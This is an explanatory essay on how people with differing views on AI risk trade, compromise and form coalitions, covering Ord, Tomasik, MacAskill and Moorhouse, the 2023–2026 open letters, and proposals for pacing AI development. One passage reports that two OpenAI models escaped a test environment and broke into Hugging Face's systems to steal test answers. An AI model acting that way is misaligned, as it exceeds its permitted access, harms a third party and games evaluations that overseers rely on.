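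A serious problem with the two funders' deal is that each of them gains by breaking it. Whatever Tom does, Ruth gets 3 more by funding her favourite: 17 instead of 14 if he keeps the deal, and 10 instead of 7 if he breaks it. The same is true for Tom. If both break the deal, they are back at 10 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each do what is best for themselves end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

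Repetition can solve it. Suppose Ruth and Tom make the same deal every year, and each would end it permanently if the other cheated. Cheating gains 3 once and then loses 4 in every later year. If δ is the chance each year that there will be another round, keeping the deal pays when

4 × δ/(1 − δ) > 3

which means that δ has to be above 3/7, or about 43%. Beliefs about AI affect this number. A funder who expects AI to transform the world before the next round of grants has much less reason to protect a long partnership, so the people who feel the most urgency may find it hardest to trust one another.

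The two could also use a penalty. Ord suggests that each side deposit money with a third party and lose it if they break the deal. Cheating is worth 3 to Ruth, as much as 0.3 units of money would achieve in her favourite project. If she is sure to be caught, a deposit of slightly more than 0.3 is enough to keep her honest. If the chance of being caught is only half, she has to deposit more than 0.6.

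Deposits don't help with what Ord calls counterfactual trust. Ruth has to believe that Tom wouldn't have funded the shared project without the deal. If he was going to fund it anyway, she could have had 17 by keeping her money for her favourite, and the deal has left her 3 worse off. A court can check what Tom paid but not what he would have paid, and even Tom may not know. Ord thinks the problem is smallest in short deals between friends, or between people whose honesty is well known. Moral trade might also lead people to start doing things that others hate in the hope of being paid to stop.

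Consequentialists, who judge actions only by their results, have particular difficulty committing to deals. Ord notes that under most forms of consequentialism, a person should break a deal whenever the money would do more good elsewhere, if nobody can enforce the deal and breaking it wouldn't hurt anyone's reputation. Many of the people who argue about AI priorities reason in roughly this way, so they need contracts, public records and a reputation for keeping promises more than most people do.

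A fair and honest trade can also harm people who took no part in it. Ruth and Tom might agree to support a policy that both consider an improvement but that makes vast suffering more likely. Ord expects the benefits of moral trade to outweigh such harms if people of all views take part, but this expectation is less reassuring when some views have very few supporters.

### Sharing the future instead of fighting for it

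Tomasik argues for compromise on a much larger scale. In his example, two movements are racing to build the first AGI, and the winner will decide what happens to nature. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if that means eliminating most wild habitats. Each side has a 50% chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

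But the ecologists care more about large animals and the variety of species than about the number of insects. So the welfarists could offer to remove only the 60% of suffering animals that the ecologists would miss least, and keep some of every species. Tomasik supposes that each side would value this deal at about 60, which is better than an even chance of getting everything. It works because each side gives up what it cares about least. People who mainly want one modest thing, such as the survival of humans on Earth, gain even more from compromise, because the others give up little by granting it.

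Tomasik thinks that in practice each side's share would depend on its chance of winning the fight, not on the merits of its case or the number of its supporters. A small but growing group might therefore do better to wait before settling. People who believe everyone deserves an equal say will dislike this way of dividing things, and Tomasik doesn't claim it is fair.

Tomasik's position shows what such a compromise might look like in AI safety. Tomasik gives great weight to suffering and has serious reservations about settling space, but would accept it because other people want it so much. In return, Tomasik hopes they will maintain safeguards against suffering.

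Some people would refuse any compromise. Suppose someone believes that the value of a happy mind grows with the square of its size. If all the matter in reach would produce a value of 100, half of it would produce only 25. An even chance of getting everything is worth 50, so this person should prefer a fight with even odds to an equal split. Tomasik thinks such views are rare. Sacred values are more common. People often become less willing to give way on something sacred when offered money for it, though they may accept a concession on another sacred value in return.

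The bigger obstacle is enforcement. Contracts work in peaceful societies with courts, but a race to build AGI may have only one decisive round, and the winner might have no reason to keep a promise afterwards.

### Would people come to agree, or have to bargain?

In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider what would happen after such a race. They doubt that most people would come to share a moral view, even with extremely capable AI advisers. People agree today on the value of health and wealth partly because these help with almost any goal. Once everyone had plenty of both, those who want as much bliss as possible and those who want people to get what they prefer would start to build very different lives.

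Their argument doesn't depend on whether moral truths exist. If they do, people might refuse to act on them because they seem too strange, or might avoid learning about them. If they don't, nothing would draw people with different starting points to the same conclusion. Even two classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently.

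MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about bargaining. Suppose most people want a pleasant and fairly ordinary civilisation, and a minority wants as much happiness as the universe can hold. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach, and both would get nearly everything they want. Groups could also share the same resources. If one group cares about bliss and another about wisdom, they could create a society of blissful, wise people. Arguments like these helped raise MacAskill's estimate of how valuable the future will be if humanity survives, from less than 1% of the best possible to between 5% and 10%.

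Bargaining works badly when two groups both want as many resources as possible and have different, very specific uses for them. No shared project is then worth even half as much to each group as its own favourite, so the two funders' deal would not work at a cosmic scale. Groups with similar views can have this problem too. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two people who both care most about worship but worship different gods. Either could probably strike a better bargain with an environmentalist than with the other.

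Bargaining also requires that many groups keep some power. If a few people control everything, the best moral views may have no one to represent them. Majority rule has a similar weakness, because a majority can ban something that matters little to it but enormously to a minority. People with very different ideals therefore share a reason to prevent a takeover by humans or AI, since each would probably lose the chance to bargain.

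### Threats

Threats could ruin this kind of cooperation. Suppose Tom can spend his unit of money on wrecking Ruth's favourite project, which would reduce what she gets from 10 to nothing. He threatens to do it unless she gives him half her money. If she pays, she gets 5 and he gets 15. If she refuses and he follows through, both get nothing. Ruth does better to pay if she believes him, but she ends up worse off than if she had never met him, whereas a trade leaves both sides better off than they would have been alone.

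Forethought warns that carrying out even a few threats could destroy most of the future's value. Someone who counts suffering 100 times as much as happiness would reject a future in which 1% of resources went to carrying out threats, as they would reject the flawed paradise with its 1% of miserable beings. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to people who do make them. So, particularly for people whose priority is preventing suffering, whether more bargaining is good depends on how well a society can prevent extortion. There is little public research on how to do this, partly because spreading knowledge of threats could encourage them. The Center on Long-Term Risk's work on safer ways for AI systems to bargain is one attempt.

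### Conventions instead of shared values

Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind and five co-authors (2025) think hoping for moral agreement is a distraction. They reject what they call the axiom of rational convergence, the idea that reasonable people would agree on a single ethics if they talked for long enough. They argue that lasting disagreement is normal in human societies, which hold together through conventions, institutions and ways of managing conflict.

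In traffic, drivers don't need to agree on where to go, or on whether the journey is worthwhile, as long as they all keep to the same side of the road. For AI, Leibo and his co-authors want communities to be able to adapt systems to their own norms, and many overlapping authorities to govern those systems with rules that change as circumstances do. People in AI safety could adopt conventions of their own, such as telling a model's developer about a dangerous flaw before publishing it. Someone who fears extinction and someone who fears tyranny could both follow that rule without discussing their reasons.

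They agree with MacAskill and Moorhouse that moral views are unlikely to converge, but they judge success differently. A peaceful patchwork of communities would satisfy someone who mainly wants people to live together without violence. MacAskill and Moorhouse would ask how much better the future could have been, and whether anyone in the patchwork speaks for beings that can't protest, such as digital minds designed never to complain.

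People also need a reason to follow conventions. Drivers keep to their side of the road because a collision would hurt them too, and people follow many other rules because their neighbours can punish them for breaking them. An AI system or a dictator that no longer depended on anyone else would have neither reason to comply. Conventions can help people cooperate while power remains divided, but they can't be relied on to restrain a person or AI system that has already taken control.

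## How have AI safety coalitions held together or split in practice?

Since 2023, people who worry about AI have repeatedly tried to unite behind short public statements. A short statement can attract people who disagree about almost everything else, but someone eventually has to decide what it requires, and arguments usually start then.

### One sentence about extinction

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published a letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it, but some people who feared AI refused. Mowshowitz recalls in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that he didn't sign because he thought the letter was deeply flawed. He complains that opponents have used it ever since to mock anyone who mentions the dangers of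 advanced AI, as though everyone with that concern had wanted the pause.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, as well as many people who thought those three were endangering the world.

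Signatories had to agree that AI might cause extinction and that this deserved serious attention, but not on how likely it was, what anyone should do about it or who should pay. The sentence called reducing the risk of extinction "a" priority, so even someone who put preventing dictatorship first could sign. It required no particular action, so signatories couldn't violate it.

Mowshowitz thinks its value was in creating common knowledge, meaning that people who worried about extinction now knew that others did too, and knew that those others knew it. That can matter a good deal if people have been keeping quiet for fear of looking foolish, but it didn't help anyone choose a policy.

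### A prohibition with two conditions

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute went further with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch on 22 October. More than 32,000 people had signed the statement when Mowshowitz wrote about it soon afterwards, and the total later passed 71,000.

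The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists a wide range of signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders, five Nobel laureates and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex.

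They also gave very different reasons. Bengio described what researchers would have to work out "to safely advance toward superintelligence", which suggests that he would accept it under the right conditions. Johnnie Moore, one of the evangelical leaders, called creating superintelligent machines immoral and completely unnecessary. The two can campaign together as long as superintelligence is unsafe. If scientists agreed that it was safe and the public wanted it, Bengio might support lifting the prohibition, but Moore presumably wouldn't. Neither condition is close to being met, so for now this disagreement doesn't hurt the coalition.

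Supporters disagreed about whether they were asking for a ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a requirement for adequate safety measures. In the same announcement, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that experts wanted to ban superintelligence. The statement's introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, whereas the announcement says "most". An AI that beat everybody at mathematics, programming and law but was much worse than people at running a company might meet the announcement's definition but not the statement's.

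The institute also published a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Tegmark claimed that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", but he seems to have reached that figure by subtracting the 5% who supported the status quo of unregulated development. The remaining 95% could include people who want more regulation but not a prohibition.

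Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, objected that any workable version of the prohibition would be much less appealing to sign. He argued that stopping every company and government from building superintelligence would require a global organisation with almost unchecked power. This objection is difficult for anyone who fears a permanent dictatorship as much as a misaligned AI. Others replied that governments already ban dangerous technologies without creating such an organisation. Scott Alexander defended stating a shared aim first and working out the plan afterwards. Tegmark said people had rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour", and Ball answered that child labour is much easier to restrict.

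Ball also said he would have stayed silent if the statement had simply said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. The condition about safety worried him because he couldn't see how research could continue under it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI and had assumed the condition was there to appeal to people like Ball. Mowshowitz doubts that Ball would really have stayed silent. But if Ball was right about himself, a clause meant as a compromise led him to oppose the statement.

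### Two camps?

Two days after the launch, people were already arguing about what the signatures revealed. Tegmark (2025), in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, claimed that the field had split in two. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members think competition or China makes superintelligence inevitable, so they want their own company or country to be the one that builds it. Camp B doesn't want anyone to race, because the result might be uncontrollable, tyrannical or deadly.

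Both camps had signed the sentence about extinction. Tegmark says he then invited the head of every leading US AI company to sign the 2025 statement, and none did. He adds that Camp A tends to prefer voluntary commitments, while Camp B tends to prefer binding standards like those for medicines, which companies can't sell until independent experts have approved them.

Working for an AI company doesn't automatically put someone in Camp A. Tegmark mentions an employee of a top company who would have signed but feared for his career. Tegmark therefore offered employees a conditional pledge, under which they would sign only if a certain number of colleagues did too, and they could choose the number.

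Several people who replied had declined to sign for reasons that had little to do with wanting a race. One, who worked at OpenAI, thought the statement was too vague to base a good law on and feared that a prohibition would drive development into secret projects. Another had signed the 2023 sentence and would "happily" have signed this one if it had stopped after the first condition, but distrusted polls and referendums for making critical decisions. A third wanted both global coordination and more safety work in case coordination failed, thought a fairly responsible company shouldn't stop on its own, and was annoyed that Tegmark's scheme had no place for this view. People do disagree about racing, but the fact that someone didn't sign is poor evidence of their position on it.

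Other critics thought the title would make things worse by asking people to choose a side. A defender answered that the old alliance had depended on a confusion, because it grouped people who wanted to prevent superintelligence with people who were trying to build it. The defender argued that politely ignoring this difference doesn't help if one of the two plans will kill everybody.

*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, another reply, distinguishes two kinds of work rather than two groups of people. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international agreement and build superintelligence later, when it is safer. Plan 2 is to make things go as well as possible if the race continues. The author is pessimistic about alignment and prefers Plan 1, but says the plans aren't opposed. Plan 2 appears to get far more money, so even someone who thinks it is more likely to work might do more good by funding Plan 1. The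 author worries that talk of sides will push people who sincerely work on Plan 2 towards colleagues who mainly want to win the race.

A commenter replied that the two plans do conflict in one respect, because people who are confident about alignment and aren't trying to stop the race have a reason to go faster. It is easy enough to fund both plans, but a single company can't both race and stop.

### Asking for brakes

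In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies made a request that people on both sides could support. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns that AI which automates AI research could advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing that process.

Signing the letter didn't require agreeing that AI should slow down now, and the letter doesn't mention extinction. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces a count from the first evening, when 546 signatories worked at Anthropic (about 10% of its staff), 350 at OpenAI (about 3%) and 199 at Google or its DeepMind laboratory (about 2%). Mowshowitz noted that Musk's company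 was conspicuously missing.

Signatories' comments show that the wording left room for conflicting views. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity had to slow the race in order to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development. A third OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, opposed stopping, looked forward to sharing the galaxy with many superintelligences and promised to fight any permanent pause. Carroll and viemccoy asked for the same tools but could disagree about whether to use them.

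Dean Ball, who had joined OpenAI by then, also signed. He didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but he thought it would be negligent not to have a plan for one. That fits with his earlier objection that supporters of the prohibition had no acceptable plan for enforcing it.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute welcomed the letter but thought it far too soft. He thought the phrase "emerging risks" would make ordinary readers think of chatbots that hack other companies, while many signatories would be thinking of machines that replace humanity. He would have asked for the option to *stop* before automated research got out of control. Mowshowitz agreed that this wording was better and that the vagueness was deliberate, but thought the word "stop" would have driven away many signatories.

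### Why company leaders signed one text and not the other

The softer wording probably helped win over Amodei and the others. The companies also had an obvious reason to like the request, summed up in the headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Each company may want everyone to slow down, but any that did so alone would fall behind, so they all gain from a government that can hold their rivals to the same rule.

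But a lot besides the wording had changed since October. AI had become much better, and shortly before the letter appeared, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test. Nolan reports that the episode alarmed people inside and outside the companies. The letter was also written by and for employees, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, so signing must have seemed less dangerous to a career. With so many differences and only two texts to compare, we can't tell how much each difference mattered. To isolate the effect of the wording, somebody would have had to show different drafts to similar groups of employees in the same week.

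The public record also overrepresents coalitions that published something, because drafts that fell apart in private mostly leave no trace. If vague drafts usually fail too, the success of a few vague statements is weaker evidence that vagueness helps than it seems.

People disagreed about whether the letter would achieve anything. One reader of Mowshowitz's post compared the letter to physicists' petitions against nuclear weapons, which had little influence even though physicists had built the bombs. Another, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, said letters like this are very useful because they give politicians cover to act.

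Amodei called for a slowdown that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first reason he gives is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. The same events could therefore have led to both the letter and his proposals, even if neither had much influence on the other.

### What should the limit be on?

Altman and Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. By the end of November, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both publicly asked for limits on AI progress, but they wanted to limit different things.

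In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the whole frontier. He opposes a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks authoritarian states mustn't build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and companies can build it safely.

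The speed limit would be a waiting period before a company could use a new model to help build the next one. Amodei suggests that the law set it at 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

The length of the wait matters a lot if the process is fast. Suppose each generation of AI needs 30 days to build its successor and can't start until the wait is over. There would be about twelve generations a year without a wait, eight with a 14-day wait, and three with a 90-day wait. If each generation takes a year to build, even the 90-day wait slows progress by only about a fifth. The proposal would therefore mainly protect against a runaway process and do much less to slow steady progress.

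On the day Amodei's essay came out, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. Companies would agree on a series of limits and would need safeguards in place before passing each one (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

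For this they need a way to measure capability. A week earlier, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had proposed perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. During the first and largest stage of training, called pretraining, a model repeatedly guesses the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge collection of writing. If p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, then

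loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If that probability rises to one in six, the perplexity falls to 6. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity. Companies would promise not to go below it until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

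In December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures and offered to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) objects that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code, solve scientific problems and act as assistants. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on this stage, so a company that had reached the limit could keep making its models more capable through reinforcement learning.

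In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among publicly available reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of capability have risen about 52% as fast as the best scores among all such models. If that also held for the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it would, especially once companies had a strong reason to put all their effort into the stages the cap doesn't cover. This is another example of Goodhart's law, since perplexity may stop tracking danger once companies start working around the cap.

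*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an employee of the testing group METR who doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure but preferred it to computing power alone, because much of the progress comes from using computers more efficiently.

| Proposal | What it would limit | What would end or raise the limit |
|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Any development of superintelligence | Scientific agreement that it is safe, and public support |
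| Amodei's speed limit | How soon a new model can help build the next | The passage of 60 to 90 days |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | How far AI can exceed human ability | Adequate safeguards |
| Pachocki's measure | How well a model predicts text after pretraining | Progress in understanding and monitoring models |

Everyone in the table wants to slow something down, but their proposals would protect against different dangers. A 90-day wait would do little for someone who expects any superintelligence to kill everybody, but someone who mainly fears that AI research will move faster than humans can oversee it might value the wait more than a limit on capability.

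The dispute between Kaplan and Pachocki looks more factual. Both want to keep AI from improving itself without human oversight, but they disagree about whether one number is a good enough guide. The daily arguments over "pace" and "pause" are also partly about numbers nobody has. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes the safety advocate Daniel Eth comparing a pause to braking, and pacing to not fitting a rocket engine that takes the car from 65 to 10,000 miles per hour. Another participant in the exchange did not know how to measure the speed limit.

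### Who benefits from the rules?

Critics have accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" for supporting regulation, as Amodei acknowledged in his September essay. Regulatory capture happens when companies shape regulation to serve their own interests, for instance by supporting rules that only large firms can afford to follow.

A few days later, Karpf (2026) raised a related worry in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* while arguing *for* regulation. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and asked why the industry should be allowed to police itself.

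The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic can afford auditors and a small start-up may not be able to. But parts of Amodei's November plan don't fit that suspicion well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that complying with the new rules shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. A company that only wanted to protect its position would probably ask for the opposite. A rule can help the company that proposed it and still make everyone safer, so knowing Amodei's motives wouldn't tell us whether to adopt his plan.

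Amodei says Anthropic starts a "race to the top" by showing that responsible practices are possible, so that competitors copy them. Mowshowitz objects that competitors also copy Anthropic's rush towards superintelligence, and that this is a bad trade-off if even the best company's precautions are woefully inadequate.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

People who take the risk of catastrophe seriously disagree among themselves, but they also have an older quarrel with AI ethics researchers, who mostly study the harms of today's systems. That quarrel intensified in 2023, when some of these researchers said the letter calling for a six-month pause dwelt on speculative dangers and ignored harm the industry was already doing.

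In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) reports that calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from AI ethics, though he had expected each side to accuse the other of stealing attention. Häggström admits to being mainly on the safety side and didn't do a systematic count, so this is an impression from reading the literature. The imbalance can also be explained without assuming bad faith. Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", as the AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker put it, will think time spent on it is wasted, while hardly anyone in AI safety thinks biased algorithms are imaginary.

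Whether one topic takes attention from another depends on whether the total amount of attention is fixed. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles a month about the dangers of AI, 60 of them on present harms. If the total stays at 100, each extra article on extinction replaces one on another danger. But suppose fear of extinction gets more editors interested in AI, and the total rises to 200, with 90 on present harms. People concerned with present harms may feel pushed aside because their share of the coverage has fallen from 60% to 45%, even though the number of articles on those harms has risen by half.

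Häggström describes two early attempts to find out which of these happens. Grunewald looked at various signs of attention and funding for AI ethics and found a substantial increase over the rest of 2023, after the burst of publicity about extinction that spring. But GPT-4 came out the same spring and could have raised interest in everything to do with AI. In Friedrich's experiment, people who first read about AI safety concerns were *more* supportive of work on AI ethics problems.

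The largest test is Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms to begin with.

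Hoes and Gilardi assigned the headlines at random, so they can tell what effect the headlines had, which nobody can do for the open letters. Their result is strong evidence against the idea that hearing about extinction makes ordinary people forget about bias or misinformation. It is weaker evidence about money and political time. People can worry about two things at once, but a foundation can't give the same money to two causes, and a parliamentary committee has limited time.

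*Views on AI Aren't Binary*, by Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, argues that the split between ethics and safety is largely false and suggests ways to work together. Institutions could give different concerns to different teams, projects could include people from many disciplines, and researchers could test contested claims, as the distraction experiments did. The paper also recommends more public input into decisions about AI and more "surprising validators", people who openly say when they agree with the other side.

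The last idea addresses a danger that arises if everyone who worries about bias also dismisses extinction risk, and vice versa. Each side then becomes easy to caricature, and people with mixed views may keep quiet because they think they are alone. Separate teams are a more limited solution. They let one organization do both kinds of work, but someone still has to set each team's budget.

### Should the movement take up jobs and surveillance?

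The same tension arose among political campaigners in 2026. Some want AI safety groups to take up the public's own worries about AI, and others fear that existential risk would then be neglected.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues for a broader coalition. In March 2026, a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. By then, a network of political groups backed by AI executives and investors had reported raising more than $75 million. Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First argues that AI safety will never match that power unless it allies with large groups of voters. These voters will protest about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, but hardly ever about extinction. In a 2025 poll, existential risk came last among worries about AI in every demographic group.

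McCoy thinks a small group of unaccountable investors and executives is behind all these worries. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, cares most about extinction but thinks campaigners have to "take side roads to get to the destination".

The commentator Anton Leicht disagrees. He fears that a movement that takes up everyone's complaints about AI would drop the one that should be central, the risk of catastrophe. A law on child safety or a halt to new data centres may be popular but do little to prevent a catastrophe. Leicht also thinks the field's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could damage both.

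Sherman's career shows how that might happen. The Center for AI Safety hired him to lead its public engagement, then parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would demand a shutdown. One episode can't show that popular campaigns usually go this way, and Transformer notes that the climate movement grew enormously without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives.

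Some simple arithmetic shows what the two sides need to estimate. Suppose a narrow bill on catastrophic risk has a 10% chance of passing. A broad bill that also covers jobs and children has a 40% chance, but legislators may cut the section on catastrophic risk along the way. If that section survives with probability q, the broad bill is the better bet for preventing catastrophe when

0.4 × q > 0.1

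so q has to be above 25%. McCoy's argument is about the first number and Leicht's is about q. Both could be right, and the broad bill might still be better or worse. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act show that bills centred on catastrophic harm can pass in at least some states. They don't show whether stronger ones could pass in Congress.

The calculation doesn't account for whether members stay after the vote. A family that joined because of a data centre behind the local school may leave once the company moves it to another county, even though the move does nothing to make AI safer. Someone who joined because nobody can hold AI companies to account has more reason to stay.

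Some groups are acting before the argument is settled. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who spent decades treating mass persuasion as a distraction, met Senator Bernie Sanders in February 2026. The following month, the Future of Life Institute announced a project with Florida's state agencies on harm from AI companion apps, including training for crisis counsellors, while it was still collecting signatures for the prohibition on superintelligence. Leicht's fear would look better founded if groups like this began to win laws on chatbots and children while their proposals on superintelligence stalled. Even then, those proposals might not have done any better on their own.
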